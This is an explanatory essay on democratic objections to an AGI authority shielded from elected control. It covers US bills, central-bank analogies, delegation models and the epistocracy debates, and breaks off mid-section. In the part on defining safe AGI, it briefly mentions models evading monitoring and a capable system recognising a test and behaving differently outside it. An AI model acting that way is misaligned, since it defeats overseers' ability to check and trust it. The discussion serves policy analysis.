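# Democratic Objections to an AGI Authority Shielded from Elected Control

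## What is an insulated AGI authority, and why do democrats object to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An AGI authority would be a public body with binding power over the development, release or use of such a system. If it were insulated, the law would keep elected officials from directing or dismissing its members. The usual model is the central bank. In most rich democracies, politicians choose the people who set interest rates, but the law stops politicians from dismissing them over a rate they dislike. Treating AGI the same way draws objections from small-d democrats, people of any party who think that whoever makes binding decisions for a society should answer to its members.

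No insulated AGI authority exists. Whether AGI exists is disputed, and there is no agreed test to settle the matter. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Legislators who want rules in place regardless write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, and identify those systems by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. One of the two main proposals in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the other at 10²⁶. The threshold has to be revised as computing gets cheaper, and whoever sets it decides how much of the industry the law covers. An AGI authority with that power would be exercising political discretion even before ruling on any model.

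Since the late nineteenth century, Congress has set up independent agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission, that sit partly outside the president's chain of command. It insulates them with a fairly standard set of tools. Members serve fixed terms that outlast the politician who appointed them, and the terms are staggered so that no president can fill every seat at once. For-cause removal means that a member can be dismissed for stated faults, such as neglect of duty, but not for disagreeing with the president about policy. Separate funding, from fees or the agency's own earnings, prevents Congress from withholding money through the annual budget. How many of these tools Congress may still use depends partly on *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 on the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

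### The licensing board and the operating board

Suppose Congress creates a licensing board that can approve, refuse or halt the training and release of frontier AI. Its seven members serve staggered fourteen-year terms and can be removed only for cause, and the board has its own source of funding. One seat opens every two years, so if nobody leaves early, a one-term president fills two seats and a two-term president appoints a majority of four only in the seventh or eighth year. Voters who elected a president to change AGI policy could therefore wait most of a decade for that president's appointees to control the board.

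Lumiere (2026) proposes almost exactly this in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a draft for discussion with Congress. A Federal AI Safety Commission would have seven Senate-confirmed commissioners, with fourteen-year terms deliberately longer than any two-term presidency. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no party could hold more than four seats. The commissioners would elect their own chair, which Lumiere describes as a step beyond the independence of the Federal Reserve, and fees on frontier developers would fund the commission entirely. It would certify frontier models before their public release, a slightly narrower power than the licensing board's because it doesn't cover training. The proposal is one person's draft, not a bill, but it shows that someone defends the full package, and it is detailed enough to argue with.

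The operating board would consist of the same seven people, but they would also control the most capable AI system. A government might arrive at this arrangement by building the leading system, or by taking custody of a model that it judged too dangerous to leave with its maker.

The difference matters because a licensing board can only permit or forbid, and it has no police. If a company defies it, the board needs judges and government lawyers to act, and some of those people answer to the president and can delay. That dependence is a real, if informal, check on the board. An operating board would depend on other people much less. It could use its system to draft legal arguments, write software or find weak points in other people's computers, and it might sell the system's labour and so fund itself even if Congress disapproved. Fourteen years without a vote therefore looks tolerable for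 a licensing board and much less so for an operating one. But companies may find an operating board harder to influence, because it relies less on them for technical knowledge.

### The case for insulation, and the objections

Lumiere wants the institution to be "structurally insulated from political manipulation" and to outlast any administration. Two quite different fears motivate demands like this.

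One is that safety measures cost money and slow development now, while the accident they prevent might have happened under another president, or never, so a politician facing an election has reason to discount it. Recent American politics offers an example, at least for those who think the danger is real. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Within days President Trump dismissed those calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Jay Clayton, the official he then put in charge of AI policy, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Trump may be right that a slowdown would give China an advantage,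 but the incentive exists either way, because any president gets the credit for a lead today and can leave the risk to a successor.

The parallel with central banking is weaker than it looks. The textbook argument for an independent central bank is that politicians court voters with low interest rates before an election, so insulation protects the public from its own impatience. Khaleej Times reported that in the autumn of 2026 voters were pushing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, while the president resisted. A board insulated from the president would also have been insulated from those voters, who wanted more caution than they were getting. If the public is the cautious party, the case for insulation has to rest on distrust of leaders rather than on protecting people from themselves.

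The other fear is that a leader would use AGI against rivals. Such a system could read an opposition's messages, break into its computers or flood a campaign with tailored propaganda. It could also do work that now requires the cooperation of thousands of officials, some of whom would refuse an unlawful order. A regulator whom the leader can dismiss would do little to prevent this. This is the stronger of the two arguments because one bad president would be enough to cause the harm, even if voters are not short-sighted and the risk of accidents is low.

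Against all this stand five objections.

- The public would have no way to remove the people who decide, either directly or through anyone it elects.
- Experts would rule on questions, such as how much danger a society should accept and for whose benefit, where their expertise gives them no better claim to decide than anyone else has.
- The AI companies could steer the board toward their own interests, the familiar trouble known as regulatory capture.
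- The board could entrench itself, using its legal protection, or the AI system in its hands, to become a power that nobody can dislodge.
- Citizens and politicians who cannot change the board's policy by ordinary means might turn on the board itself and bring down the safety rules along with it.

The first two objections would hold even if every member of the authority were honest and capable, because they concern who is entitled to decide. The rest are predictions, which the record of other bodies can support or weaken.

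### What is on the table in the United States

No one in Congress or the White House is currently promoting a design with these protections. The proposals vary widely in how much power they would give the government over AI companies, but each bill would give that power to a department whose head the president can dismiss.

The most drastic proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, proposes a new cabinet-level agency, a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI development until the agency is running and has rules in place. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the ordinary definition of AGI, so on this wording the ban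 would cover AGI. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says the introduced version would ban AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which is a somewhat higher bar. Advanced systems below that bar would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and some violations could bring up to twenty years in prison.

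This Department of Artificial Intelligence would have much the same powers as the licensing board, and Sanders and Casar would also have it supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built. It would have none of the board's insulation, because a cabinet secretary serves at the president's pleasure and the summary contains no fixed term or limit on dismissal. Experts would sit on an advisory board. The president could also influence the length of the pause, which under the House bill lasts until the department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write light rules.

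Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Standard reports that neither has become law.

The Frontier Act, H.R. 9925, is much milder. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license auditors, called independent verification organisations, but the bill contains no general licence for AI models. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would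 have to retain one of these organisations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the under secretary's post through a clause in a list of definitions. The clause has the secretary of commerce make the appointment, gives the Senate no vote on it, and sets no term of office. The title of a LessWrong critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is fair on this point. The critique also finds it odd that the under secretary may raise the computing threshold above 10²⁶ operations but may not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computation, only Congress can extend the law to those systems.

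Section 8 gives the secretary of commerce personally the power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Congress receives a copy of every order.

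These are serious checks on a secretary who acts too readily, but they do less to restrain one who fails to act. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours, but only for the secretary's consideration, and no federal official may restrict a frontier model on such grounds except through section 8. A president who wanted a dangerous model to stay in service would need to persuade or replace only the secretary. The bill does no better at addressing the fear about rivals, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

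The bill was still in committee at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would override only those state AI laws that are less strict, and it would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the reported changes affects who appoints or dismisses the under secretary. If the bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control after the November midterms. Another bill, S. 2938, whose text is on congress.wiki, would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment. It too would place its programme under a cabinet secretary, at the Department of Energy.

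The White House has taken a different approach. Executive order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. Instead, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Each company promises to place internal controls on its models, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and to have an independent committee of its board of directors oversee the whole process.

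Nothing in the accord is enforceable. The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the last layer of oversight is the company's own board. So the people who decide whether a model is safe enough answer to directors, who answer to shareholders. Democrats who object to an insulated public board because voters cannot remove its members have at least as much reason to object to this arrangement. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all pledged earlier to halt or delay unsafe work and then did nothing meaningful to honour the pledge.

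On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes a body that coordinates federal policy, does not present itself as a regulator and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a member. The Force is nearly the opposite of the seven-member board, because the president picked its head, can dismiss him at any time and will be the first to read his reports. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play in managing it.

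## Which decisions about AGI may a democracy give to an unelected body?

The objection that voters cannot remove the members of an insulated AGI authority is stronger for some kinds of decision than for others. Few people want an elected official to grade a laboratory test, but many more would object if seven commissioners decided who should receive the income from AGI. A legislature that writes the licensing board's statute therefore has to choose which decisions to hand over.

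### Why legislatures give power away

Legislators delegate partly because they lack the time and knowledge to set interest rates or approve drugs themselves. That explains why they hire experts, but not why they protect experts from dismissal. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes this point in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, noting that experts could publish their advice and let elected officials decide.

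A better reason for the protection is that some promises aren't credible unless the person making them gives up the power to break them. The standard example is a promise of low inflation. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation for next year, and unions and employers agree on wages based on that figure. The government now has a reason to break its promise. If it lets prices rise by 5%, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls in time for the election.

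But the unions can foresee this, so they assume 5% inflation and demand wages to match. If the government then holds inflation at 2%, wages are too high for the prices firms can charge, and firms lay people off. To avoid that, the government lets inflation run to 5%. The country ends up with higher inflation but no more jobs than if everyone had believed the promise. As Alesina and Tabellini recall in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that society would do better with an independent central banker who strongly dislikes inflation.

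Economists call this a commitment problem. It is worse than ordinary impatience because other people expect the promise to be broken and act accordingly. Suppose an AGI licensing law forbids the release of any model that fails a safety test, and a company spends $10 billion training a model that fails. A cabinet secretary who can waive the rule will be tempted to make an exception, because the money is gone, a foreign rival is months behind, and the company's workers and customers vote. A company that expects the waiver will spend less on passing the test. A board with no election to win can threaten more credibly to refuse a release, and so might have to refuse less often.

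This justification can stop applying. In lecture slides on his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) quotes a 2017 exchange in which the economist Larry Summers told him that central bank independence might no longer be justified in its current form, because the main problem had become too little inflation. Tucker answered that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus needed after 2008, since it was unpopular with savers, who vote in large numbers, and nobody would have trusted politicians not to inflate away the debt afterwards. An AGI board could face the same challenge. If engineers found a reliable way to control advanced systems, a hasty release would do less harm, but the board's members might still have a decade left to serve.

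Delegation also gives politicians someone to blame. Brookings (2016) notes that independent central banks are convenient targets when the economy disappoints. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) model a politician who cares only about re-election and the benefits of office. He keeps the tasks that win over groups of voters or attract campaign money, and delegates the risky ones. If Congress behaved like this politician, it would keep control of AI contracts and tax revenue but let the board decide how much risk of catastrophe the country should run, because no member would want to be responsible for that decision. The tests below suggest that it is also one of the decisions an unelected board has the least claim to make.

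### What politicians and bureaucrats work for

Alesina and Tabellini (2007) ask whether society should give a single task to a politician or to an independent bureaucrat. In their model, the result is the sum of the official's ability, effort and luck. Officials choose how hard to work before they know how good they will be at the task, and everyone else sees only the result.

The politician wants to be re-elected, so he has to deliver a result at least as good as voters would expect from an average replacement. He maximises the probability of meeting that standard and gains nothing from far exceeding it. The bureaucrat wants to look talented to professional peers and future employers. She maximises the expected value of her perceived ability, so every improvement in the result helps her.

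Write V for the variance of ability among the people who might do the job, and N for the variance of luck. If effort a costs a²/2 and both jobs are equally rewarding, then in equilibrium:

- the bureaucrat's effort is V / (V + N);
- the politician's effort is about 0.4 / √(V + N).

Most candidates are about equally able at a routine task. With V = 0.25 and N = 1, the bureaucrat's effort is 0.2 and the politician's is 0.36. Ability varies much more on a hard technical task. With V = 4 and the same N, the bureaucrat's effort rises to 0.8 and the politician's falls to 0.18. The bureaucrat works harder because a good result is now stronger evidence of talent. The politician works less because his chances of re-election depend more on the talent he happens to have, so extra effort helps him less. These results do not depend on bureaucrats being cleverer or more public-spirited than politicians.

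These formulas also give reason for caution about an AGI board. N is large when it is hard to judge from the results how well an official did the job. With V = 4 and N = 400, both officials make little effort, but the politician's effort (0.02) is twice the bureaucrat's (0.01). Alesina and Tabellini don't treat poor monitoring as an argument for politicians, since it reduces both types' effort, though in their formulas it reduces the bureaucrat's faster. They also point out that professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can, which would lower N for the bureaucrat. Whether this helps an AGI board depends on how many of those peers work for the companies it regulates.

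In the model, voters may prefer either a politician or a bureaucrat to share out gains, depending on how the bureaucrat would divide them. Suppose three voters are dividing a cake. A politician needs only two votes, so he gives two voters half each and the third nothing. He can also keep their votes with less effort, because they are getting the third voter's share. The bureaucrat gains nothing by favouring anyone. If voters don't yet know which of the three they will be, they prefer her when the law can instruct her to divide the cake equally and they trust her to obey. If her division would be arbitrary, cautious voters prefer the politician, who gives a share to two of the three. Alesina and Tabellini cite an Indian case in which an independent commission distributed revenue among the states more equitably than a commission that included politicians.

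Their companion paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians? Part II* (2008), gives politicians a clearer role. Politicians do better when it is unclear what society wants and policy must be able to change course, or when the losers from a policy need compensation. Bureaucrats do better when short-termism is a problem or vested interests have a lot at stake. AGI policy has all of these features, so the model gives no single answer on who should control AGI policy as a whole.

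### How far should the central-bank model extend?

In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), the economist Alan Blinder, who had recently been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that the usual defence of the Federal Reserve's independence applies equally to tax policy, even though Congress writes the tax code itself. The defence is that monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to arrive, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit.

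Blinder responded by asking whether the central-bank model should cover more of government. He sketched an independent tax authority, "without necessarily advocating" it. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, and how to divide the burden between rich and poor. Appointees with fixed terms, removable only for cause, would work out the details, perhaps subject to a yes-or-no vote in Congress on the whole package. He thought this compatible with democracy because Congress would give up this power by an ordinary vote and could take it back by another. The argument seems to apply to AGI at least as well as to tax.

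Tucker thinks that difficulty keeping promises is not enough to justify insulating a decision from elected politicians. Every part of government has this difficulty, so politicians would have little left to decide. He adds that unelected agencies should not make big choices about distribution or basic values, a limit he believes most citizens accept without being told.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone draws a similar line in his work on non-majoritarian bodies, which hold public powers but are neither elected nor directly managed by elected officials. Majone (1998) accepts that giving such bodies important powers raises new problems of legitimacy. His solution starts by separating efficiency from redistribution. A policy that corrects a market failure, such as pollution, can in principle leave everyone better off, so citizens can judge the body by its results. Redistribution takes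 from some people to give to others, and only a majority can authorise that. Decisions about AGI often do both. When the licensing board refuses a dangerous model, it protects everyone but also shifts customers to the rival whose model passed.

The philosopher Philip Pettit asks instead whether politicians have a personal stake in the decision. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he argues that even officials who care about the whole community also care about re-election, and that this distorts some of their decisions. Drawing electoral districts is the obvious example, and few people think a country becomes less democratic when it gives that job to an independent commission. Pettit had argued in an earlier article in the UNSW Law Journal that wanting public decisions to rest on reasons is no argument for letting politicians control more of them.

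Deciding who may use a powerful AGI system is a distributive choice, which Tucker and Majone would normally leave to elected officials. But an incumbent who could use the system against rivals would have a personal stake in who gets access, just as incumbents have in where district boundaries are drawn. Pettit's argument then favours keeping the choice out of the incumbent's hands.

### Six tasks and five tests

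Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full criteria from Tucker's book. Five of them concern the task that a legislature wants to delegate:

- The legislature can specify the goal, in terms that let others monitor whether the agency is meeting it.
- Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- There is a commitment problem.
- The agency's instruments can be confidently expected to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can assess them.
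- The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or choices that materially shift political power.

Two further conditions concern the country. Its legislative committees must be able to oversee the agency, and its society must be able to reward good officials with esteem, because their reputation keeps them to their mandate. Tucker requires all seven conditions, as well as wide public debate beforehand.

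Applied to six tasks that an AGI authority might take on, the five tests give roughly these results.

| Task | Clear, monitorable goal | Stable preferences | Commitment problem | Instruments known to work | No big choices about distribution, values or power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a model against a fixed danger threshold | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Passes, if the tests are sound |
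| Setting the tolerable risk of catastrophe | No | No | Yes | No | No | Fails |
| Ordering an emergency halt | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
| Allocating access to a scarce system | Only with a formula | No | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Choosing the values a state-run system follows | No | No | Weak | No | No | Fails |
| Sharing out the economic gains | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |

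Congress may delegate measurement to an unelected board because it has already made the political choice by setting the threshold. The remaining work is technical, and politicians would be tempted to interfere with it whenever a favoured company failed a test. The weak point is that a test can miss an ability that users later find, so outside experts need enough access to the models to check the board's results.

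An unelected body should not decide how much AGI risk is tolerable, because that means choosing the goal itself. Tucker contrasts financial stability, where nobody seriously calls for more crises, with environmental policy, where public support is badly divided. AGI looks more like the environment. In the autumn of 2026, some members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence, while the White House relied on voluntary promises. A board could not end that disagreement by setting a risk limit. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, argues that handing an unsettled dispute to an agency only moves the dispute and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

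The emergency halt has perhaps the strongest commitment problem of the six, since the pressure to keep a profitable system running is greatest when it is already in wide use. Tucker's rules on emergencies, as Money and Banking reprint them, require the law to specify in advance how democratic accountability works when an agency reaches the limits of its powers, and they leave any extension of those powers to elected officials. Congress could follow the Frontier Act's 45-day provisional order and let the board stop a system for that long, after which only elected officials could continue the halt. Those officials would then face the same pressure to let the system run. Congress could instead let the halt continue unless elected officials override it in public. Tucker's rules allow overrides if the statute spells them out and requires openness about their use. Politicians could still restart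 the system, but they would have to take public responsibility for the decision.

His rules also forbid ruinous fines. A long halt could ruin a small developer too, which is another reason to limit how long the board can act alone.

Whether the board should decide who gets access to an AGI system is disputed, because Pettit's reasons for insulation conflict with Tucker's reasons against it. Congress could narrow the disagreement by setting a formula. If it reserved fixed shares of the system's capacity for hospitals, universities and public agencies, and barred the system's use in campaigns, the board would be applying a rule, much as India's independent commission did. Without a formula, the board would decide whose research goes first.

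Choosing the values of a state-run system fails almost every test. If millions of people asked such a system about abortion, or relied on it to decide who qualifies for a benefit, whoever chose its instructions would be making policy on questions that legislatures exist to debate. Also, nobody has a proven way to make an advanced system follow a chosen set of values in every situation.

Sharing out the gains from AGI is unsuitable for an unelected body because the task is entirely about distribution. Alesina and Tabellini would add, however, that a trustworthy bureaucrat acting on instructions might do it more fairly than a politician. There is also a commitment problem, since workers who accept losing their jobs to AGI in return for a future income need some assurance that a later government will pay it. An ordinary law setting out who is owed what would give them some protection without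 letting a board choose the amounts.

The operating board also has a problem under the fifth test. Controlling the most capable AI system would itself change the distribution of political power, even if the board had a narrow mandate and whichever of these tasks it used the system for.

### Can legislators set the goal and leave the means to experts?

Defenders of insulation can answer the failures in the table by proposing that elected officials choose how much risk to accept and the board work out how to stay within that limit. British monetary policy works this way, with politicians choosing the inflation target and the Bank of England setting the interest rate. Tucker similarly recommends that politicians decide, or at least approve, how severe a shock the financial system should be able to withstand.

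The reply is good as far as it goes, but legislatures seldom do their part. Congress tells the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", one of several vague mandates that Tucker lists, and leaves the agency to decide what is adequate. American law puts no number on financial resilience either, Money and Banking observe. Vagueness is convenient for legislators, who can claim credit for safety without approving any particular risk. It also makes appointments more important. When the objective is specific, new members have little room to change policy. If Congress told the licensing board only to keep AGI "reasonably safe", each new majority on the board could decide what that meant. (The constitutional limits on such vague instructions are a separate matter, which arises with the courts.)

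Even a precise goal leaves some value judgements to whoever chooses the means. For example, a test might check whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A stricter pass mark would block more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones that might have sped up the search for medicines. Engineers can estimate how many dangerous models would pass and how many harmless ones would be blocked, but their training does not qualify them to decide how many delayed medicines are worth accepting to prevent one attack.

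Blinder acknowledges the same difficulty at the Federal Reserve, where members who agree on every forecast can still vote differently because they give unemployment and inflation different weights. Tucker rejects any neat division between politics and administration, and says that only politics can determine what counts as political. Congress would therefore have to give the licensing board some guidance on how to weigh the two kinds of error, as well as on the overall risk.

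### Can a law define safe AGI?

An inflation target is easy to monitor. Statisticians publish the figure every month, a persistent miss soon becomes obvious, and the central bank can usually correct it. A target for catastrophic risk would have none of these advantages. Suppose Congress capped the chance of an AGI catastrophe at 0.1% a year. A board that kept to the cap would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and a careless board that allowed 1% a year would have a 90% chance. Congress would learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about which board it had. The careless board would need about 300 years to have a 95% chance of presiding over at least one catastrophe, and Congress would discover the mistake only after the harm was done. This is the large-N case in Alesina and Tabellini's model, where the bureaucrat's concern for her reputation does little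 to make her work.

Finance has a milder version of the problem. Money and Banking mentions two ways to express a goal for financial resilience: a limit on how often society should expect a major crisis, or an estimate of how much economic output is at risk. Economists can at least base such estimates on past crises, whereas there has never been an AGI catastrophe to learn from.

Legislators could instead set observable limits. The law might prohibit a model from evading its monitoring in more than one of 10,000 standard trials, or from giving a novice more than a stated amount of help with a dangerous pathogen. A board could enforce such a rule and outsiders could check its work, which is why measurement rates so well in the table. But a model could pass the trials and still be unsafe, because companies will learn to train for them and a capable system may recognise a trial and behave differently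 outside it.

So somebody has to keep revising the trials, and whoever does so holds much of the discretion that Congress thought it had kept. Blinder's yes-or-no vote offers one way to share that power. Each year the board would propose new trials and thresholds, which would take effect only if Congress approved the whole package. If Congress deadlocked, companies would be building new systems under tests designed for old ones. Congress could avoid this by letting the revisions take effect unless it voted them down. The rules would then keep up with the technology, but an unelected board would set them whenever Congress could not agree.

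## Does technical expertise give anyone the right to decide?

If expertise alone entitled the board to make rules, Congress would not need to vote on them. Philosophers call this view epistocracy, which means rule by those who know most, or a system that gives them more political power than others. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the well educated. As the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), Mill also thought that elected assemblies should choose experts to write the laws instead of writing them themselves. That second idea comes close to an insulated AGI authority.

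Applied to frontier AI, the epistocratic argument runs as follows:

1. Some people know far more than others about what frontier AI systems can do.
2. A mistaken release could do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
3. On matters this serious, people have a right to competent decisions by competent people.
4. Specialists in frontier AI are competent to make these decisions, while voters and politicians are not.
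5. So the specialists should make them.

The third premise comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), who calls it the competence principle in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He imagines juries that convict a defendant after ignoring the trial, or because they believe a conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and the state has no right to enforce it, even if the defendant is guilty and the same jury decided all its other cases carefully. By the same reasoning, a cabinet secretary who waived a failed safety test without reading the results would wrong the public even if the model later proved harmless.

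Brennan mainly objected to universal suffrage, and he suggested requiring citizens to pass an exam before voting. His book *Against Democracy* (2016) also considers an "epistocratic council" that could veto any democratic decision, according to a review from the Cato Institute. The licensing board's veto would be much narrower, covering only the training and release of AI models, but the justification would be similar.

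The competence principle doesn't establish the conclusion, though. Brennan claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, and leaves open whether experts should be. A president who studied the test results and took good advice on what they meant would satisfy the principle. So the fourth premise is too strong. It is true of careless politicians but not careful ones, and experts can be careless too. Competence also depends on the subject. Someone who has trained large models for ten years may have no idea how a hospital would cope if its computers failed for a week.

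### Does knowing more make someone the boss?

Brennan avoided claiming that experts should rule because David Estlund, another philosopher, had already attacked that claim. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so a government needs some other justification for its power.

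Estlund proposes that the justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race should rule the others. But a view can qualify even if it is wrong. Otherwise, if one religion happened to be true, its believers could rule everyone else based on a truth that nobody else had reason to accept.

Estlund points out that people who pass a test of knowledge may share hidden biases that cancel the benefit of what they know. This is a problem for rule by AI specialists, who have often worked for the companies that build frontier AI. People who choose a field also tend to think its products are worth having. A citizen may reasonably suspect that this biases the specialists' judgement. On Estlund's view, she doesn't have to prove it, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat a claim to rule based on expertise.

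But democracy can pass Estlund's test without being especially wise. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, because trials tend to get things right. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for the same reason, provided that the procedure does better than chance and better than any other method acceptable to all qualified views.

Better than chance is a low standard when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a government faces ten independent decisions on dangerous models and cannot get any of them wrong. If it gets each decision right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. At 99%, the chance is about 90%. If experts really were that much more accurate, insisting on equal power for everyone would make a catastrophe much more likely.

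But the experts would need to show that they were more accurate. Engineers can point to bridges that have stayed up, but nobody has a record of preventing AGI catastrophes. A specialist who claims 99% accuracy is therefore asking for trust on the decisions where she has the least evidence. Experts can more easily show their accuracy on narrower questions. If testers predict that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network, and users try for a year to make it do so and fail, the testers have earned some trust in predictions of that kind.

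Estlund's theory has its own critics. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan finds "because I know best" a better answer than "because there are more of us", and suspects that the acceptability test comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Much depends on who counts as qualified. If that includes both people who would gladly defer to experts and people who never would, neither expert rule nor democracy is acceptable to everybody. In *The distribution of authority*, Quong (2010) argues that epistocracy involves no more authority than democracy does, and that Estlund assumes without saying so that equal shares of power are easier to justify than unequal ones. Quong then defends that assumption, so his criticism changes the argument for democracy more than the conclusion.

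In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), Thomas Christiano gives a different reason for equal shares of power. People disagree about justice, and their judgement is biased toward the interests and experiences they know best. He argues that any standard for picking out the most competent people will therefore be partisan, and that those who receive less power will have good reason to think that their interests count for less. The licensing board's seven seats, for example, could go to engineers who build models, researchers who look for their failures, specialists in biological weapons or economists who study unemployment. Each group of experts would worry about different things, so whoever writes the eligibility rules also decides part of the policy.

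The board's defenders have a good reply to the expert/boss objection. Congress would choose the commissioners for their expertise, but their authority would come from a statute passed by elected legislators. This answers Estlund's question as long as people have reason to accept the original grant of power. The harder question is how much power a legislature can hand over in this way.

### Deferring to experts without deferring blindly

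The political philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks citizens' permission alone doesn't give experts the right to decide. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she compares such permission to authorising a dictator, and argues that citizens who did that would not be living in a democracy merely because they could change their minds later. She cares whether citizens have any reason to expect decisions that fit their own interests, values and aims. If they have none, she calls their deference politically blind. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way.

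Lafont argues that a citizen who knows nothing about neural networks can still rely on a board if she has reason to think it would decide as she would after studying the evidence. It is not enough that the board is likely to be right, since an accurate board might pursue goals she rejects. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont applies this to central banking. Experts may set interest rates, but citizens must first have settled, through an inclusive political process, the goals those rates serve, such as low inflation and low unemployment.

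A licensing board that measured models against a threshold set by Congress would meet this condition. A board told only to keep AGI "reasonably safe" would have more difficulty, because citizens could only guess from the commissioners' opinions whether it would favour caution or speed.

Even so, Lafont's objection counts much more clearly against a board with an empty mandate than against insulation from elected control itself. She uses "blind" for the extreme case in which citizens have no reason to expect agreement, and she says she is not demanding direct control. Published votes, a written risk policy and public hearings before appointment would give citizens some reason to expect one kind of decision over another.

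### Are many heads better than a few expert ones?

Landemore challenges the assumption that experts know better. She argues that a group's intelligence depends on both its members' ability and their cognitive diversity, meaning the variety of ways they see a problem, look for solutions and predict results. She relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who concluded from mathematical models that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group solves problems together. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion and the others, each noticing something different, gradually find the flaws in the case against the defendant.

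When a group merely pools its predictions, ability and diversity matter equally. The arithmetic is simple:

*squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their predictions*

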